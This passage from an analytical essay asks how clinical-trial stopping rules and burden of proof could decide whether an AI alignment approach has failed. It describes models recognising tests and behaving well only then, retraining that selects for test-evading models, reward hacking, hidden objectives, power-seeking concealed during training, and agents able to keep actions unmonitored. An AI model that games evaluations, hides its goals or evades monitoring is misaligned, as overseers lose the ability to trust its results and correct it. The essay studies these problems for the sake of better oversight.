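If the approach fails three times as often as its backers claim, the developer has slightly better than even odds of finding out from the first model and will almost certainly know by the fifth. The rule is less likely to catch an approach that fails only twice as often as claimed. Adding up the failures of all five models would help, but the developer would have to wait for the fifth model to get a result. A limit of 25 failures in 15,000 cases detects a doubled failure rate 84 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent.

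The developer could also set a lower limit for reporting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that staff on a possible US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level that requires a pause. In the invented example, six failures might trigger a report to the board. A model with the claimed failure rate would reach six failures about 8 per cent of the time, and one with three times that rate would do so 88 per cent of the time.

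### When models recognise the tests

If the models recognise 80 per cent of the cases as tests and behave well in all of them, failures can occur only in the other 600. At three times the claimed failure rate, the average number of failures then falls from 9 to 1.8, and the chance of seeing nine or more on one model falls from 54 per cent to about 1 in 9,000.

| Share of cases recognised | Average failures at three times the claimed rate | Detection on one model | Detection over five |
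|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 54% | 98% |
| 20% | 7.2 | 30% | 83% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4% | 19% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

With 80 per cent recognition, an approach five times as bad as claimed would show an average of three failures per model, the number its backers had promised.

The 80 per cent figure is invented, but models do recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that all 12 models they studied could tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance, and that each leading company's newest model did this better than its older ones.

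A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the rule only if it also changes the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. The assumption that a model behaves perfectly in every case it recognises is therefore pessimistic. But Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, so recognition can affect behaviour. Even if a model recognised only 50 per cent of cases, the invented rule would have less than a one in five chance of working.

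A developer could count only the cases that the model did not recognise as tests, but it would then need 15,000 cases to get 3,000 useful ones. It would also need a way to identify the useful cases, which is difficult because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The unrecognised cases may also be unusual, for instance because they are shorter and offer fewer opportunities to misbehave.

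The rule also needs to cover tests that nobody can interpret. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The invented rule has no category for such a result, so a developer could record fewer than nine failures and carry on. Some drug trials count a patient who drops out as a treatment failure, which removes any temptation to let patients who are doing badly drop out. Counting an invalid test as a failed one would give developers a reason to build tests that models do not recognise.

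Another remedy is to measure the power of the tests by planting a fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, describes an exercise in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Other teams then tried to find the objective without being told what it was. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. An outside auditor who sees only the finished model may therefore have much less power to detect a fault than the developer's own staff.

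If the tests miss a planted fault, the developer knows the tests are inadequate. The developer learns less if the tests catch it, because, as Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* points out, the space of possible misaligned models is large, and the one that matters may not resemble any that a team thought of building.

### What a test score stands for

A test score is a surrogate endpoint even if models cannot recognise tests, because it stands in for the outcome people care about, which is how a model will behave when it has real tools, real access and more ability than its predecessors. In the heart-rhythm trial, encainide and flecainide met the surrogate endpoint in every patient who was randomised, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

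*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case of this at OpenAI that year, during limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such surprises: some behaviour may appear only in settings unlike those in training.

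Test scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When OpenAI reported its joint tests with Anthropic, it warned that the tests put models in deliberately difficult situations and do not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. It also said it keeps making its tests harder and moves on from any test that models pass perfectly.

That is good practice for finding faults, but it would make the invented rule unreliable. If the cases for the fourth model were hard enough to double any model's failure rate, an approach that met its claim would have a 15 per cent chance of a false alarm on that model instead of 0.4 per cent. The developer could correct for this by also giving the new cases to an older model and measuring how much its failure rate rose. Without some comparison of this kind, nobody could tell whether a change in the failure rate came from the models or the tests.

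Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. When the limit is nine, a dispute over a single case can determine whether the approach is judged to have failed. Anthropic concedes that behavioural tests don't clearly distinguish an error from an intentional pattern of bad behaviour. Under its working standard, a warning sign deserves a response if it makes well-informed experts think the model is less well aligned than expected, or has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. Anthropic also says these judgements must take account of competitors and regulation, so a transcript that would count as a warning in a calm year could be dismissed as noise when developers are racing each other.

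In many drug trials, a panel of doctors judges each event without knowing which treatment the patient received. AI developers could similarly use judges who do not know which model or method produced a transcript.

A developer could still dispute the result by blaming the testers. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that with enough optimisation pressure, researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned. The rule would therefore have to limit that pressure, for example by capping how many times testers may rewrite a prompt before they count the answer.

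Another difficulty is that the more trustworthy evidence may be less persuasive. As the title of the Redwood essay suggests, the people who would have to give up an approach are more likely to accept evidence they can see in a model's actions than a reading of its internal activity. But in his 2025 post as evhub, Evan Hubinger expects behaviour to become less informative as models improve, and puts more hope in looking inside them. He argues that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly, but that it is not clear it can do so without thinking about it.

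### One model is not 3,000 patients

The chances given for the invented rule assume that the cases are independent. This is roughly true in a drug trial, because each case is a different person. But the 3,000 test cases all go to the same model, and a single flaw can cause failures in every case that triggers it.

Suppose that each flaw produces three failures. At the claimed rate, a model would have one such flaw on average, and three flaws would produce nine failures. The chance of nine or more failures would be 8 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent if failures were independent. The chance of at least one false alarm across five models would rise from 1.9 to 34 per cent. The developer could count distinct causes instead of failures, but it would then need many more cases to find enough causes, and people would argue about whether two failures had the same cause.

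The invented rule also has no control arm. Suppose the first model fails three cases and the fifth fails nine. The approach may have stopped working, or the fifth model may be more capable and able to do more damage, and would have done even worse under any other method. In a clinical trial, researchers would settle this by comparing two groups treated at the same time.

A developer could train a second copy of the model with a different method, but for its largest models this would be very expensive. It would also take more data than the invented rule does. If the control model failed three cases and the other failed nine, the approximate formula for comparing two arms gives

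z = (9 − 3) / √(9 + 3) = 1.7

which falls short of the ordinary limit of 1.96. The invented rule gets by with nine failures because it compares them with a fixed figure, the claimed 1 in 1,000. It can show that the backers' claim is false, but not that another approach would do better.

Researchers already run randomised trials of AI, but mostly to answer questions other than whether an alignment approach has failed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets standards for studies of how AI systems affect the performance of human participants.

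*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) sketches a controlled test of an alignment method. The method is eccentric, since it would train models to hold an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology, but the test plan is sensible. Researchers would register the analysis in advance, train models from several families by several methods, and repeat each training run from different random starting points. Models from other families would grade the answers without being told which training method produced them. Researchers would also keep the test scenarios out of all the training data, and the scenario writers would not see the training materials.

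The plan also compares each model's behaviour when it appears to be observed and when it does not. A small difference would count in the method's favour only if the rates of deception and harm were also low, since a model that misbehaved equally in both conditions would show a small difference too. The test would be affordable on small models, but applying the results to large ones would mean assuming that they carry over, just as a trial with a surrogate endpoint assumes that the surrogate predicts the clinical outcome.

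### A method that keeps changing

A drug trial normally tests the same compound throughout. Even a change of dose partway through the aducanumab trials left people arguing about what the trials had tested. AI developers, with good reason, change their training methods with every model and often while training one. For example, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, and reduced the problem by adjusting its standard methods. A trial-style rule should not discourage such changes.

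But the adjustments make it hard to say what has failed. If the third model in the invented example fails 11 cases, the developer can repair the training data and describe the fourth model as the product of a new approach, with no failures counted against it. If every failure leads to a fresh start and the repairs achieve nothing, an approach three times as bad as claimed would still have an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one model through in three attempts.

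Carrying the record forward can instead lead a developer to abandon an approach that works. Suppose the first three models misbehave at three times the claimed rate, and the developer then finds the cause and brings the last two down to the claimed rate. The five models would have 33 failures in total on average, and under the pooled limit of 25 the developer would give up the approach more than nine times in ten.

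The backers could avoid some of this by stating at the start which parts of the approach are essential. For example, an approach might rest on the claim that human ratings, with help from other models, can steer a model more capable than the raters. The developer could then change the data, the scoring and the length of training without changing the approach, but if it stopped using human ratings, it would have to admit it had switched approaches. The rule would also need to limit the number of repairs. Medicine has the same difficulty with families of drugs, and resolving it after torcetrapib took about ten years and three more compounds.

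### Training until the tests pass

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* concedes that a developer's tests will become less reliable if it repeatedly trains, tests and retrains a model. Each round selects to some degree for models that evade the tests, so the model that finally passes may be one that is good at evading them. How soon this happens depends on how good and how varied the tests are. The paper says a developer with excellent versions of all the methods it lists could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but a handful of rounds could be too many for a developer with only two or three methods and bad luck.

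The damage also depends on how the developer uses a failed test. Suppose 20 of every 100 training recipes produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, 18 aligned and 8 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 69 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adjusts each failing model until it passes, and the adjustments teach the model only how to pass, all 100 pass and the chance falls back to 20 per cent.

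Real practice falls between these two cases. Anthropic's procedure calls for finding and treating the cause of a warning sign rather than the symptom. That should keep its practice closer to the first case, but an outsider who sees only the final score can't check whether it does.

Fresh cases, as in the invented rule, solve part of the problem, because a model cannot have memorised them. But if the same people write them in the same style, training can still adapt to that style. It would be safer for an outside body to write the final cases, keep them sealed and allow each model one attempt. That body would also record how many earlier versions the developer had tried, since a pass by the 40th version is weaker evidence than a pass by the first.

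### A failure that happens only once

A stopping rule relies on counting bad outcomes, so it works only if people survive them and can act on what they learn. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers may be unable to solve alignment by trial and error, because losing control of an AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. If so, the clearest proof that an alignment approach had failed would come too late for any stopping rule to help.

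The absence of such an event is also weak evidence. If five models cause no catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as 45 per cent per model, by the exact version of the rule of three. That limit applies only to models like the first five. In Rennes, 84 people had taken the drug without serious harm before the fifth cohort started on 50 milligrams a day, but none had taken that much every day.

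Anthropic limits its own procedure for this reason. It expects the procedure's two main assumptions to start failing once models reason substantially better than people. The rounds of repair may never end, and a model that passes may have found ways around the tests that no human tester would think of. Developers would then need a training process they trusted in advance to produce an aligned model, without being able to reliably check the result. Hubinger calls this task "one-shotting alignment". He suspects the best evidence would come from first trying the process on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

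A rule for this situation has to use early signs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests watching whether developers can fix deception, reward hacking and jailbreaks, and whether the fixes keep working as models get larger. Persistent problems would be evidence that alignment is hard. The invented rule doesn't take such trends into account because it is applied to each model separately. If the average number of failures doubled with every model, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, the first three models would all pass about 98 per cent of the time. The developer would usually get its first alarm from the fourth or fifth model, which might be the one that was too dangerous to test.

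A rule based on the trend could give an earlier warning, but only by extrapolating from very few data points. Three equally safe models could plausibly produce counts of one, two and four.

### Objections to having a rule at all

Some people doubt that agreed criteria are a good idea, even if they could work. *An 'AGI Emergency Eject Criteria' consensus could be really useful* proposes getting at least 70 per cent of AI researchers to agree on which properties of an AI system would justify halting all AI development. Laboratories could then try to demonstrate those properties in harmless toy systems before anyone built a dangerous one. A commenter supported the idea but worried that everyone would continue until somebody met the criteria, and that the criteria might be poorly defined.

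Developers are continuing even without agreed criteria, so a criterion would do harm only if it made them less cautious. It could do that by silencing people who would otherwise object. In the example with 80 per cent recognition, all five models would almost certainly pass, and each pass would look like further confirmation. Publishing the test's estimated power next to every result would reduce this danger. A pass would be much less reassuring if the same page reported that the test had a 1 in 9,000 chance of catching the problem.

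Another commenter expected some researchers to answer that no property would make them support a halt. That answer would be useful to know, because people who cannot name any result that would change their minds should have little say in deciding whether a result is bad enough to halt.

Hubinger raised a different objection in a 2025 post. He still took the Apollo level of difficulty seriously because developers had met only the easy versions of the problem. The misaligned behaviour they had found was overt, and people could still check the models' work directly. He worried most about long training on tasks that reward a model for influencing the world, which could favour models that seek power and hide it. He thought developers had barely begun such training, which two years earlier he had given a 20–25 per cent chance of being catastrophic.

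This is a sound objection to reading too much into a pass. An approach that meets its claim will get all five models through about 98 per cent of the time, whether alignment is easy or becomes hard only with more capable models. A pass should therefore not change anyone's opinion about which is true. A failure would still be informative, because it would mean that the approach could not manage even the easy version. The backers should therefore state which kinds of training the claim covers, and test it again when developers move on to longer tasks, as OpenAI had done by July 2026.

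It is also possible to accept that an approach has failed and simply turn to another, as most of the researchers who dropped a method have done. This is reasonable, and it is how medicine treats a failed drug. But repeated failures should count for something. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment is hopeless or that each new approach has a one in three chance of working. After n failures, their probability that it is hopeless should be

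1 / (1 + (2/3)ⁿ)

which is 60 per cent after one failure, 77 per cent after three and 88 per cent after five. These figures depend heavily on the one in three, and on the approaches being truly different. Five ways of training on human ratings might all fail for a single reason and deserve to count as little more than one failure. Still, anyone who keeps replacing failed methods ought to be able to say how many failures would make them doubt the whole project.

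### Who should have to prove what

The hypothetical rule puts the burden of proof on the critics, because the developer continues unless there is strong evidence against the approach. A different rule could require the developer to show that the model's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 3,000 cases without a failure. If the model failed between one and eight of the 3,000 cases, neither side could prove its case, so the decision would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

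| True rate of severe misbehaviour | Model passes if critics must prove failure (eight or fewer) | Model passes if the developer must prove its claim (none) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 5% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 46% | 0.01% |
| 3 in 1,000, with 80% of cases recognised | 99.99% | 17% |

Reversing the burden of proof makes the rule much less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested. A model that behaves well in 80 per cent of the cases because it has recognised them will still usually fail at least one of the others. If it recognised every case, it would pass under either version of the rule.

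A developer following this rule would often have to hold back a good model. A model that only just met its claimed failure rate would pass 5 per cent of the time, and even one ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Testing more cases would make this less common. With 10,000 cases, the developer could allow up to four failures, and a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 would pass 76 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent.

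The choice depends on which mistake is worse. If wrongly relying on a failed approach costs r times as much as wrongly giving up a sound one, the developer should rely on it only when the probability that it has failed is below

1 / (1 + r)

For r = 19 this is 5 per cent, and for r = 999 it is 0.1 per cent. When a mistake could be irreversible, r is very large, and the burden of proof should fall on the developer. It should shift to the critics if the only decision is whether researchers should keep studying the approach, because wasting a few salaries does little harm compared with losing a method that might have worked.

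Medicine already divides the burden of proof this way. Researchers may keep testing a drug until there is a good reason to stop, but the company cannot sell it until it has shown that the drug works. A stopping rule can be lenient about futility because an unproven drug stays off the market. But developers will use an unproven alignment approach in their next product unless they have some other reason to hold it back.

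Safety cases are meant to change that default. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace these structured arguments to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at each formal checkpoint and give a board legal authority to refuse permission to train the next model.

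OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. It introduced what it calls a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before Astra's wider internal use. In August it was holding back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company did not say in that statement how much more evidence it needed.

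However, a safety case can succeed even if no alignment approach works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses two kinds of safety case for misalignment, neither of which requires the model to be aligned. An inability case argues that the model is unable to cause serious harm, and a control case argues that the controls around the model would prevent the harm even if it tried. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers what a company would need to build a developer's model into its own products. A case based on the model's alignment would be valuable because it would hold wherever the company used the model, but the paper reports no known example. It also argues that an inability case from Google DeepMind was really a control case, since it assumed oversight that the company would not receive with the model.

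OpenAI's September pause ended in much the same way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after the company had tightened its security and barred internet access. These changes are good reasons to think the training had become safer, but they don't show whether the methods used to produce the escaping model work. OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. Controls can fail too. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, which OpenAI says has since been patched.

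Moving the burden of proof to developers makes it harder to release a dangerous model, but developers can meet that burden with stronger safeguards, and the alignment approach may go years without being judged. To judge the approach, the safety case would have to include a claim about it and the result that would refute that claim. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that anyone who calls a system safe should also say what would show it to be unsafe, and that a useful answer includes a named person, a date, a number, and a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested.

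For the hypothetical approach, the developer could promise to withdraw its claim if any model fails at least nine of its 3,000 test cases or recognises more than a tenth of them as tests. If models recognise a tenth of the cases, the chance of detecting a tripled failure rate over five models is still about 94 per cent.
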